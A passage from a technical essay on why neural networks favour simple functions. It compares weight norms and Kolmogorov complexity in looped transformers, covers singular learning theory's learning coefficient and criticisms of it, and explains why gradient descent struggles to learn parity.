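The theorem applies to looped transformers. These run the same block of layers over and over and add a blank position to their working space at each step, so they can carry out any computation that a program can. Every weight must be a multiple of some fixed step δ, up to a maximum size. For any function f that a program can compute on every input, the theorem in the November 2026 version of the paper states that

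min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Here θ is the list of weights, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares, which standard weight decay penalises. The minimum is over looped transformers of every size that compute f exactly. The symbol ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

A weight of δ or −δ adds 1 to the left-hand side, a larger weight adds more, and a zero adds nothing. We can therefore read the left-hand side as the number of non-zero weights needed when they all have the smallest possible size. If K is 2^20 bits, or about a million, its base-2 logarithm is 20, and the formula gives about 52,000 weights.

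Each of these weights accounts for about 20 bits of the program. Its sign, δ or −δ, supplies only one bit, and the rest comes from its position. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million places for a single non-zero entry, so the choice of place alone can record about 20 bits.

The first half of the proof shows that a network with small weights always has a short program. If the network has m non-zero weights, we can reduce it to at most about m neurons by removing those with no non-zero incoming weights, which do nothing. The program lists the position of each non-zero weight, using about log₂ m bits, plus a few bits for its value and bookkeeping. It also includes a fixed piece of code that simulates looped transformers. For 52,000 weights, the positions take about 16 bits each, or roughly 820,000 bits in total. So a network with far fewer non-zero weights can't compute a function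 with a K of a million bits.

The second half starts with a program and builds a network. Musat stores the program as a pattern of zeros and δs in a square table of weights. A table with b rows, b columns and k non-zero entries has as many possible patterns as there are ways to choose k places from b², and the logarithm of that number is how many bits the table can hold. A small circuit of about 11b extra weights keeps track of a row and a column and reads one entry per loop. The network copies what it reads into its working space. Another set of weights, the same for every program, then decodes the program and runs it on a simulated universal machine.

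As K grows, the minimum sizes from the two halves converge slowly. For a program of 2^20 bits, the proof's formulas give a table with 2,622 rows and columns and about 387,000 non-zero entries, more than seven times the 52,000 that the theorem suggests. A better choice of table would reduce the number of non-zero entries, but 52,000 is still only a rough guide at this size.

Weight size can also stand in for program length during training, at least in principle. Musat proves that if training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖ₚᵖ, then as tasks become more complex, the best possible solution compresses the data about as well as the best trade-off between error and program length. The penalty must have the right strength. If the best total description takes about 2^20 bits, each weight of the smallest non-zero size should add about 20 bits to the penalty, to make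 up for the division by log₂ K in the theorem.

This result covers only the global optimum, meaning the best setting among networks of every size. Musat doesn't study whether training would find it, and there is reason to doubt that it would, since training missed the compact solution in Shaw and colleagues' experiment.

### From small weights to random weights

Musat's theorem doesn't establish the volume argument either. As Buzaglo and colleagues note, under a uniform prior every weight setting is equally probable, so a learner that picks the most probable setting has no basis for favouring simple functions. The preference appears only when we add up the probabilities of all the settings that compute each function. Weight decay, by contrast, directly favours some settings over others.

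Musat also examined whether random weights reproduce Solomonoff's prior, and the results so far are mostly negative. In a series of ever larger looped transformers, each network's weights can be drawn independently from a single distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit as the networks get larger, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number settles at a finite value, almost no network ever produces any output.

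The second case arises because the non-zero weights are too sparse. To produce output, a network needs some neuron with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output. Musat calculates that if an average of 100 non-zero weights are scattered over ten million places, the network has at most a 0.2% chance of ever producing output or halting.

The first case is less damaging to the volume argument. A network that computes a simple function can be padded with many non-zero weights that do nothing useful, so its norm may be large. A shortage of small networks therefore doesn't mean a shortage of simple functions. Musat leaves open whether large random looped networks favour functions with short programs. Sampling experiments on ordinary networks, which don't loop, have given more encouraging results.

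Another idea is to weight each function directly by its smallest norm, as Solomonoff weights programs by their length. Musat finds that this can't give a proper prior, because the weights would sum to infinity however steep the penalty. The number of functions with programs of up to K bits grows roughly exponentially with K, but the weights would shrink more slowly, exponentially in K/log₂ K.

### Networks as circuits

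Most networks have a fixed number of layers and don't loop, so each step of a calculation needs its own weights. It may be more natural to compare them with circuits, which compute an output by passing bits through AND, OR and NOT gates.

A small circuit always has a fairly short program. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) counts at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, so describing one with 1,000 gates takes at most about 21,500 bits. But a short program that runs for many steps can need a huge circuit. If a program repeats one step a million times, it needs only the step, a loop and a counter, whereas a circuit needs separate gates for every repetition unless there is a shortcut. A looped transformer can reuse the same weights for each repetition. Program length and circuit size differ most for functions that have short programs but take many steps to compute.

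Jacot studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its output to its input. Jacot adds up the sizes of the weights, counting those with more influence on the network's output more heavily. If this total is R, we can delete all but roughly R²/ε² of the connections and change the output by at most ε. We can then turn the remaining network into a circuit of about the same size, up to logarithmic factors. Jacot also builds a network from circuits by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. This works for functions that don't change too abruptly.

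These two constructions don't match as closely as Musat's do. Converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. So if the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising R guarantees only a circuit with about a million, ignoring constants. Jacot suggests that the gap may affect only functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps.

Jacot also gives a reason to hope that training can find small circuits. Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is normally very hard, and no known algorithm does much better than trying every possibility. The search may be easier for functions that are hard to approximate, meaning that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot proves that the sum of such functions has a complexity of at most a constant times the sum of their complexities. This makes the set of functions of limited complexity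 nearly convex, so a mixture of two members is also in the set or close to it. Convex problems suit methods that improve a solution gradually, because they have no poor solutions that every small change would make worse. Jacot estimates from published error rates that large language models are far inside the hard-to-approximate regime.

But the near-convexity is a property of functions, while gradient descent changes weights, and Jacot hasn't proved that training finds a small circuit. Preliminary work suggests that a network may learn one sub-circuit at a time, pausing at nearly flat parts of the loss between them. If the best circuit is a sum of small ones, the search time might then grow exponentially only with the size of the largest of them.

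A chain of sub-circuits, in which each uses the previous one's result, is harder to learn. Earlier results suggest that a network can learn the sub-circuits one by one, but apparently only if the intermediate results correlate with the final answer. Without that correlation, getting the first sub-circuit right doesn't reduce the loss, so gradient descent gets no feedback on partial progress.

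## The case that simplicity is a matter of local geometry

Bushnaq, Musat and Jacot all compare weights with programs or circuits, whereas singular learning theory starts with the weights. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed it over more than 20 years as a theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner gives every weight setting a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Watanabe used the theory to derive a measure of complexity that doesn't involve programs. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, argues that this measure can disagree with program length.

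### Why counting weights fails

Statisticians often measure a model's complexity by counting its adjustable parameters. This works for regular models, such as a straight line fitted to points. In a regular model, every setting of the parameters gives different predictions. Near the best setting, the loss looks like a bowl, rising with the square of the distance in every direction.

Neural networks break both conditions, since we can rescale a ReLU neuron's weights or alter an idle neuron without changing the output. In the AXRP interview, Murfet says that rescaling alone would be a dull technicality, because it works the same way almost everywhere. The theory is interesting because some regions of parameter space allow more changes that leave the output the same than others do.

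A toy network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a × b. If the right multiplier is 1, the best settings form a curve, and we can move along it from any point without changing the function. If the right multiplier is 0, the best settings are the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. From the origin we can change either weight without changing the function, but not both at once. Both cases have two weights, so the number of weights doesn't distinguish them.

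### Volume and the learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory instead measures the volume of parameter space around a solution where the loss stays close to its minimum. Suppose a single weight w is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we accept any value whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum. If the loss is w², w must be within 0.01 of zero. That is 1% of the range, so specifying that w lies there takes 6.6 bits. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to be within 0.1 of zero, which is 10% of the range and takes 3.3 bits.

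The gap widens as we become stricter. At a tolerance of 10^-8, the shares are 0.01% and 1%, and the costs are 13.3 and 6.6 bits. The learning coefficient, λ, describes this rate. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the share of parameter space with a loss within ε of the minimum behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. For w² the share is ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2, and for w⁴ it is ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. In both cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. Each halving of the tolerance then adds λ bits to the parameter-space cost.

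The toy network's crossing has a multiplicity of 2. If a and b are uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is (ab)², about 5.6% of the square has a loss below 0.0001. The figure for w² is only 1%, although λ is 1/2 for both.

When the loss is a sum of squares, each square adds 1/2 to λ, so a regular model with d weights has λ = d/2. If a model has ten weights but its loss is a sum of only eight squares, as in one of Murfet's examples, λ is 4. In such cases 2λ is the number of weights that affect the loss. But a network's loss can be flatter than a square in some directions, as with w⁴, and then 2λ is no longer such a count. λ can also differ from one solution to another, so researchers usually work with a local learning coefficient, which describes the loss near one setting of the weights.

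Unlike in Bushnaq's volume bound, the settings counted here only need a low average loss.

### The free energy formula

Watanabe's main theorem concerns the free energy, which is the Bayesian learner's total log loss over n examples. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state it as

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded with high probability.

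Here w₀ is a setting with the lowest expected loss, Lₙ(w₀) is its average loss on the n examples, and the logarithms are natural.

We can see roughly where λ log n comes from. If a setting's average loss exceeds that of w₀ by k, then n examples multiply its weight relative to w₀ by e^(-nk). Settings with k well below 1/n keep most of their weight, and those with k far above 1/n lose almost all of it. The settings that keep their weight started with a share of about V(1/n), which is roughly n^-λ. As in Solomonoff's regret bound, the learner's extra loss is about minus the logarithm of that share, or λ log n. After a million examples, this is about 10 bits if λ is 1/2 and 5 bits if λ is 1/4.

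Watanabe also showed that after n examples, a Bayesian learner's expected loss on a new example exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient. Halving λ therefore halves the number of examples needed for a given accuracy, so the same coefficient that measures how much of parameter space a solution occupies also determines how much data is needed to learn it. The formula doesn't cover the computation needed to search for a solution, because it applies only once the Bayesian update has been computed.

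If two solutions fit equally well, the learner increasingly favours the one with the lower λ. If one fits better, the choice depends on the amount of data. Suppose one region has λ = 10, while another has λ = 100 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example. The second region's complexity penalty is larger by 90 × ln n, but its total loss is lower by 0.01 × n. Beyond about 104,000 examples, the difference in loss exceeds the difference in penalty, and the learner switches to the more accurate region.

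Murfet's group looked for similar switches during the ordinary training of transformers with about three million weights. They found four or five distinct stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve. Murfet acknowledges that no theorem shows that the prediction for Bayesian learning also holds for gradient descent.

### Programs that survive misreading

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) found that even when the weights are literally a program, λ depends on how well the program tolerates errors as well as on its length.

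Murfet and Troiani consider a universal machine that reads a program's code from a tape and runs it for a fixed number of steps. Ordinary codes are isolated points, so volume means little. To fill the gaps between them, Murfet and Troiani let the machine misread symbols. The weights are the chances of each possible misreading, and an ordinary program is the point where all these chances are zero. The machine may read a symbol many times during a run, and each reading can go wrong independently. Murfet and Troiani also give every answer, including the true one, a tiny fixed chance of error. With this adjustment, the loss grows with the square of the chance that misreading spoils the answer.

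Now take one symbol with two possible values, and let ε be the chance of misreading it each time.

1. If a single misreading can spoil the answer, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small. The loss then grows like ε², so λ is 1/2.
2. If the program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings, a wrong answer takes at least s + 1 of them. Its chance is at most proportional to ε^(s+1).
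3. The loss then grows no faster than ε^(2s+2), so λ is at most 1/(2s + 2).

A 2024 version of this example gave a looser limit of 1/(s + 2). For a program that survives one misreading, that limit is 1/3, compared with 1/4 here.

For instance, a program might use the symbol in three separate runs and take a majority vote. If each run has a 1% chance of misreading the symbol, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If we accept a loss of up to 0.0001, which here means a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, a program without voting can tolerate a misreading chance of 1%, while the program with voting can tolerate almost 6%. A larger region around the voting program's code therefore stays within the accepted loss.

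The Bayesian learner can therefore give different weights to programs of equal length. Suppose two programs have 100 symbols each and give the same answers. If every symbol in the first is fragile and affects the answers in its own way, its λ is 50. If the second still gives the same answers when any one symbol is misread, its λ is at most 25, and it will dominate once there is enough data. Even a 150-symbol program with this protection would beat the fragile one, because its λ would be at most 37.5. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, gives the 100-symbol program 2^50 times as much weight as the 150-symbol one.

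It's unclear how often a longer program could gain in this way. Voting needs extra code, which the machine can also misread, and nothing can correct a misreading in the last step before the answer. Murfet and Troiani's bound therefore covers only a chosen set of symbols and assumes the machine reads the rest perfectly. They don't claim that error correction lowers λ when the machine can misread any symbol.

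They also worked through a six-rule machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. There are 30 ways to misread an entry in its code. When the machine ran for two steps on six short strings, 24 of these misreadings never changed the answer if they were the only error in a run. The effects of the other six also cancel out in two combinations, to a first approximation. The loss therefore grows quadratically in only four of the 30 directions, whereas a regular model's loss would do so in all of them.

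The geometry also depends on the universal machine. If the machine has a built-in table of answers for some part of a program, it never has to execute that part, so misreading that part does no harm. Switching universal machines changes K by at most a constant, but Murfet and Troiani know of no similar guarantee for λ.

### Same function, different training

Two weight settings that compute the same function have the same Kolmogorov complexity, but they can have different learning coefficients. A Bayesian learner can therefore prefer one of two algorithms even though they always give the same answers.

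Gradient descent can also behave differently at two parameter settings that compute the same function. If one copy of the toy network starts at a = 0, b = 0 and another at a = 0, b = 1, both output zero for every input, so they have the same loss. If the right multiplier is 2 and the loss is (ab − 2)², the slope is 2(ab − 2)b for a and 2(ab − 2)a for b. Both slopes are zero for the first copy, so its weights never move. The second copy has a slope of −4 for a, so with a step size of 0.1 its first step takes a to 0.4, and it goes on to learn the multiplier.

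In a real network, random starting weights would almost never land exactly on such a point, but slopes are also small nearby. Training may therefore stay near highly degenerate settings for a long time, for reasons separate from how much volume surrounds them. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current weights, so a short program for the same function elsewhere in parameter space doesn't affect its next step.

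### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why networks generalise. A network with 500,000 weights can train on 50,000 images of handwritten digits and then do well on new images, whereas we would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to predict new points badly. The apparent explanation from singular learning theory is that regions with a low λ come to dominate, these regions contain simple functions, and simple functions generalise. Skalse objects to the second step, because nothing in the theory guarantees that a low λ goes with a simple function.

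Skalse's counterexample uses a 15-weight formula for polynomials, but a formula with two weights, a⁵x + bx⁴, shows the same problem. The model expresses x when a = 1 and b = 0. Near that point, the loss grows quadratically in both directions, so λ is 1. The model expresses x⁴ when a = 0 and b = 1. Small changes in a then have little effect because the formula raises a to the fifth power, and λ is only 0.6. By this measure, x⁴ is simpler than x. Moving the fifth power to the other weight, which gives ax + b⁵x⁴, reverses the order, although both formulas can express exactly the same functions.

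A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map, and Skalse objects that the theory's general theorems leave both unspecified. The theory's guarantee of good generalisation holds relative to the learner's own prior, which may be poorly suited to our problems. The theorems also describe the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already explains good generalisation. The puzzle is why networks generalise well from so little data.

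Skalse thinks that regions with low λ probably do contain simple functions in real networks, because the networks' parameter-function maps favour functions with low K. But Skalse argues that this bias already explains generalisation, so we don't need λ.

In a comment on Skalse's post, Murfet was unsure which polynomial had the lower λ in the 15-weight example but accepted that models of this kind exist. Murfet replied that λ measures how complex something is to express with a particular model's weights, and isn't meant to measure complexity across all models. This is a fair defence of λ, but in making it Murfet concedes Skalse's main point, that we need to know something about the architecture before we can infer from a low λ that a function has a short program.

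Another response, *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, suggests that Skalse should have said first that singular learning theory addresses a different question from the one most people care about. Foré adds that Skalse's preferred explanation also concerns models in which many parameter settings give the same function, so it could count as part of the theory.

Vaintrob supports the objection about limited data in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, warning that the formula's errors at realistic amounts of data could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. The limit also depends on the loss being exactly flat. Suppose the loss is w⁴ plus a millionth of w². In the limit the squared term dominates and λ is 1/2, but this happens only when the tolerance falls to about 10^-12, which corresponds to a trillion examples. Until then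 the learner behaves as if λ were 1/4. So for real networks, the growth of volume at the tolerances the data can support probably matters more than the exact value of λ.

### Turning λ into a description length

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) showed that λ measures a description length if the code is built from the network's own probability distributions. In this setup, a sender and a receiver both know the architecture. The sender first describes one of the distributions the network can represent, then uses it to encode n examples.

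There are infinitely many distributions, so the sender and receiver agree on a finite list that includes a close match for every distribution. Each entry's codeword has as many bits as it takes to specify that entry in parameter space. A longer list allows a closer match but needs longer codewords, and the best trade-off is a tolerance of about 1/n. The message is then longer than one from a sender who knows the true distribution by λ log n, minus the same small correction for multiplicity as in the free energy formula, plus a bounded amount.

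With a million weights and a million examples, a regular model would need about 10 million extra bits, while a network with λ = 1,000 would need about 20,000. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some weight setting reproduces their distribution exactly.

The same reasoning suggests that a network with a low λ should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights. If it has d weights and we allow the loss to rise by ε, it needs (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, to leading order. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different points in training. They estimated λ by letting the weights wander randomly near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They then rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the coarsest spacing that raised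 the loss by no more than 0.5.

Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer spacing. Over a selected range of training for each model, a straight-line fit against estimated λ accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the number of intervals needed. However, both quantities tend to rise during training, and plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives a similar curve, so the correlation could partly reflect how long the model had trained. Compressing the weights by factorisation, which replaces large tables with products of smaller ones, gave a less regular pattern. For the largest model, the relationship levelled off late in training.

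The estimates are also hard to believe as absolute values. They were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights, and they change with the settings of the random walk. If λ were 500 for the 6.9-billion-weight model, the formula would give less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but storing just the sign of a weight takes one bit. Urdshals and colleagues accept that the true values probably differ from the estimates, so they compare estimates only for the same model at different times. Their results suggest that the estimates track something related to compressibility, but don't confirm the formula.

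Troiani and Murfet connect λ directly to Solomonoff's mixture by constructing a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner. The program uses random bits to pick a small region of parameter space, samples a data point from the model at the region's centre, then narrows the region and repeats. The region narrows fast enough that the error in the log-probability of the t-th data point is at most 1/t². These errors total at most π²/6 however many data points there are, so the program gives any data a probability within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of the Bayesian learner's.

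By the regret bound, the total log loss of Solomonoff's mixture then exceeds the Bayesian learner's by at most a constant that accounts for the program's length, including its description of the model. Under Watanabe's conditions, the mixture's loss is therefore at most nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, with the same multiplicity correction and a bounded remainder.

This is only an upper limit, and other programs in the mixture may do much better. For the million-switch lock, λ is the same for an alternating code as for a random one, so a Bayesian learner over the weights needs the same amount of data to learn either. Solomonoff's predictor can learn the alternating code from far fewer examples, because a short program generates it. A low λ guarantees that the ideal predictor will learn quickly, but a short program may exist even when λ is high.

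## The case that search decides: the parity problem

The volume bounds and Watanabe's theorems describe learners that consider every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single setting in small steps. If no series of small steps leads to a solution, gradient descent won't find it, even if the solution has a short program or fills a large share of parameter space. Learning theorists such as Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Emmanuel Abbe and Ohad Shamir have studied this limitation for years. Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni use it against the argument that weights stand in for programs, with parity as their main example.

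### A short rule that a simple method can find

In the parity problem, a learner sees random 50-bit strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones. The labels depend on a secret set of positions. A string's label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise, so flipping a bit changes the label exactly when the bit is in one of the secret positions.

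A program for this rule needs a line or two to count the ones, plus enough bits to name the subset. There are 19,600 subsets of three positions, so naming one takes about 14 bits. There are about 1.3 × 10^14 subsets of 25 positions, so naming one takes about 47 bits. The program for 25 positions is only 33 bits longer, or about four typed characters.

A few dozen examples determine the subset, because a wrong subset gives the right label for a random string only half the time. After 24 examples, there is about a 0.1% chance that any wrong three-position subset still fits. For 25-position subsets, the same confidence takes 57 examples. Each extra bit needed to specify the subset therefore requires about one more example, so the number of examples needed grows with program length, in line with Solomonoff's theory.

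The learner can work out the subset from the labels without testing the subsets one by one. Let s₁ be 1 if position 1 belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't, and define s₂ and s₃ in the same way. With three inputs, if the string 110 has label 1, then s₁ + s₂ is odd. If 011 also has label 1, s₂ + s₃ is odd, and if 111 has label 0, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. The first and third sums differ only by s₃, so s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the subset is positions 1 and 3.

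This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, except that here it only tracks odd and even. According to Vaintrob's *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, the probability that N random examples fail to determine n unknowns is about 2^(n−N). So for 50 inputs, 60 examples are enough 99.9% of the time, and the calculation takes roughly 50³, or 125,000, steps. Gaussian elimination needs correct labels. When some labels are wrong at random, the general method in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) takes only slightly less than exponential time.

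A network can also express the rule easily. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) describes a well-known network that computes any k-bit parity with one hidden layer of k + 1 neurons. Every neuron receives the same count of the chosen bits but switches on at a different threshold. With output weights of 1, −4, 8, −12 and so on, the total alternates between 1 and −1 as the count rises.

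For the parity of all 50 bits, this network has about 2,650 weights, all whole numbers between −200 and 200. If we draw each weight uniformly from those numbers, the function's parameter-space cost is at most about 23,000 bits. By Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, a learner that draws random networks of this size until one fits would need about 160,000 examples, out of 10^15 possible strings, to get its error rate below 10%. So parity has a short program and a moderate parameter-space cost, and it needs little data.

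### Why the slope hides the answer

Parities on two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings. At least one position belongs to only one of the subsets, and flipping that bit changes one label but not the other, so the strings form pairs with one agreement and one disagreement each. A guess with 24 of the 25 positions right therefore scores 50%, the same as a guess with none right, so the score doesn't show partial progress.

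Gradient descent doesn't guess subsets, but it has the same problem. Write the bits and labels as +1 and −1, and let p(x) be the correct label for the string x. Let f(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be the rate at which that output changes as we change one particular weight. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope for that weight is

average of f(x)g(x) − average of p(x)g(x).

Only the second average depends on the target, and it measures the correlation between g and the parity. Different parities are uncorrelated, like perpendicular directions, so no function can correlate strongly with many of them. If g stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. Its typical correlation with the 1.3 × 10^14 parities on 25 positions is therefore at most about 0.00000009. For the 19,600 parities on three positions, the limit is about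 0.007.

An average over m random examples has an error of about 1/√m, so detecting a correlation of 0.007 takes about 20,000 examples, while detecting one of 0.00000009 takes about 1.3 × 10^14. With fewer examples, the part of each step that depends on the subset is mostly sampling noise. Vaintrob compares this to hunting for treasure with a box that shows "warmer" or "colder" when pressed. The box gives the true reading once in 2^100 presses and a random one the rest of the time, so it would take about 2^200 presses to tell which reading comes up more often.

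Abbe and Sandon (2018) illustrated the failure in *Provable limitations of deep learning*. They coloured each square of a 13-by-13 grid black or white at random and labelled each picture by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers learned the labels of 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination could have found the rule from about 180 labelled pictures.

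### The statistical query bound

Michael Kearns proved that parity is hard for learners that make statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. Such a learner chooses a function of the string and label, asks for its average, and receives an answer that may be off by up to some tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the full data distribution fits this description, because each component of the gradient is such an average.

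We can see roughly why parity is hard for these learners by counting:

1. If a query's correlation with a parity is smaller than τ, the learner may receive the same answer as it would if the labels came from coin tosses. The query then reveals nothing about that parity.
2. The squared correlations add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more.
3. Each uninformative answer therefore rules out at most 1/τ² subsets, and a learner that faces N possible subsets needs about Nτ² queries.

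With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million subsets. Finding 25 positions out of 50 then takes about 130 million queries, and finding 50 out of 100 takes about 10^23. Doubling both the string length and the number of positions adds about 50 bits to the program but multiplies the number of queries by about 800 trillion. For three positions out of 50, the bound is less than one query, so it doesn't rule out fast learning.

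Vaintrob stresses that the theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, such as P ≠ NP. But it does have conditions. The strings must be uniformly random. If every string contained a single 1, for example, its label would show whether the position of that 1 was in the subset. The answers must also be inexact, and the theorem allows their errors to be chosen to help the algorithm as little as possible. Finally, the theorem covers a whole class of parities, because an algorithm could learn any single one by having the answer built in.

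Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a related result in which the errors are ordinary random noise. If the noise added to each gradient has size σ and each step uses m examples, the error rate on a random parity from the class is at least

1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + c)^(1/4).

Here c is the average squared correlation between two parities drawn from the class, which is 1 divided by the number of subsets. J is the sum of the sizes of the gradients the network would receive if its labels were coin tosses. For 50 positions out of 100 and very large batches, the last factor is about 0.00000006, so the network's accuracy stays close to 50% unless J/σ is in the hundreds of thousands or more. With one example per step, the last factor is about 1 and the bound is no longer useful.

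### A single parity with a one-line program

Ordinary networks also fail to learn the parity of all the bits, so the hidden subset isn't the only source of difficulty. The program for this function doesn't need to specify a subset, so it is one line long, plus at most a few bits for the length of the string. Kearns's theorem doesn't apply to this single function.

Shoshani and Shamir proved that this happens for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. The training score is the average of the network's output times the correct label, so it is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and 1 for one that computes the parity exactly. For any fixed parity on k bits, the absolute value of the score almost certainly stays below e^(−k/18) unless the number of steps, or another quantity such as the network's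 width, is exponentially large in k.

For example, suppose a network with 3,000 hidden neurons is trained on the parity of all 2,000 bits of a string. The starting weights and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the step size is 0.1. After a million steps, the probability that the score is at least 10^-48 is below 10^-42.

The proof bounds the average squared correlation between the parity and a neuron with random weights. This average depends on how often the neuron is active on both of two random strings. That probability depends only on how much the two strings overlap, and we can expand it in powers of the overlap. Powers below k contribute nothing, because they can't involve all k bits at once, and the higher powers contribute very little. The average squared correlation is therefore below 6e^(−k/4).

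Training then behaves almost like a random walk through parameter space. Some settings have useful slopes. For instance, if a neuron puts equal weight on all the relevant bits, its correlation with the parity can shrink as slowly as 1/√k. But these settings are so rare that a random walk is very unlikely to reach one.

The theorem doesn't cover all the failures it helps to explain. It excludes training on small random batches, and for squared error it covers only a single neuron. It assumes that the noise in each step is as large as the starting weights, which is unusual in practice. Its constants are too loose to prove anything about 50-bit strings. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard for a much wider range of networks. Within the theorem's setting, though, the amount of search needed to learn parity, which has a one-line program, grows exponentially with the length of the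 input.

A long program can also be easy to learn. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of 50 inputs, with arbitrary weights that take 10 bits each to specify. The program needs about 500 bits for the weights alone, but gradient descent on a single linear neuron learns it quickly because the slope for each weight is proportional to that weight's own error.

### Hidden progress on small subsets

Networks can learn parity when the subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 network designs on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with subsets of two, three and four positions. For every combination of design, batch size, loss and starting distribution, at least one step size solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string length, and the exponent increased with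 subset size. In most designs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly.

A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network saw. These results suggest that training is not a blind search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one.

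They explain the progress with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. The slope of the loss with respect to weight i is, up to sign, the correlation between whether the neuron is active and the product of the label and input i. If input i belongs to the subset, multiplying by it cancels it from the parity, leaving a parity on k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the product is a parity on k + 1 bits. The neuron is active when most inputs are positive, and this majority vote correlates more strongly with parities on fewer bits.

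With 51 inputs and a subset of two, the slopes are about 0.056 for the two relevant weights and 0.0011 for the other 49, so training can pick out the relevant inputs well before the accuracy improves. With a subset of four, the slopes are only 0.0011 for the relevant weights and 0.00007 for the rest. Going from a subset of two to a subset of four adds about eight bits to the program, because naming the subset takes about 18 bits instead of 10. But it raises the number of examples needed at each step to detect the larger slope from about 300 to about 760,000, a factor of more than 2,000.

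Barak and colleagues also point out that a random network has an exponentially small chance of correlating noticeably with a parity on a small subset. Yet for a subset of fixed size, the number of training steps grows only as a power of the string length. Gradient descent can therefore find a function far faster than random draws would, but the theorem of Shoshani and Shamir shows that it cannot make progress on the full parity. Volume does not predict how hard the search is in either case.

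### Changing the starting weights

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that the full parity becomes easy to learn if every starting weight in the hidden layer is exactly +1 or −1. A ReLU network can then learn it in one step of full gradient descent on the output weights, provided the number of hidden neurons is on the order of the fourth power of the string length. They also proved that a similar network with Gaussian starting weights does no better than guessing unless it trains for exponentially many steps.

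We can see why by looking at one neuron. If its weights are all +1 or −1, its weighted sum determines how many inputs differ in sign from their weights. Whether this count is odd or even gives the parity of the input, apart from a sign that depends only on the weights, so the output layer only has to extract the parity from the sum. If the weights vary a little around +1 and −1, inputs with different counts can produce the same sum.

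The team also trained deeper networks on 50-bit strings. Test accuracy fell as they added more variation to the +1 and −1 weights, and even small amounts of variation prevented learning on longer strings. Choosing the starting weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2 didn't work either. The target has the same short program in all these experiments, so its program length can't explain the difference.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved a much more general result. If some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, a network of reasonable size can learn it about as well by gradient descent on one example at a time. We can compute the network's starting weights efficiently without knowing which function in the class is the target. These weights make the network work like a computer running the learning algorithm. An update from a single example can store that example in the weights, whereas averaging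 over a large batch blurs the examples together.

A network of this sort can learn parity by elimination, so Vaintrob's post goes too far in extending the impossibility result to every architecture, starting point and batch size. With the right starting weights, gradient training can be as powerful as any other efficient method. But someone has to build the learning algorithm into those weights, because ordinary random weights don't contain it.

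### Supplying the intermediate steps

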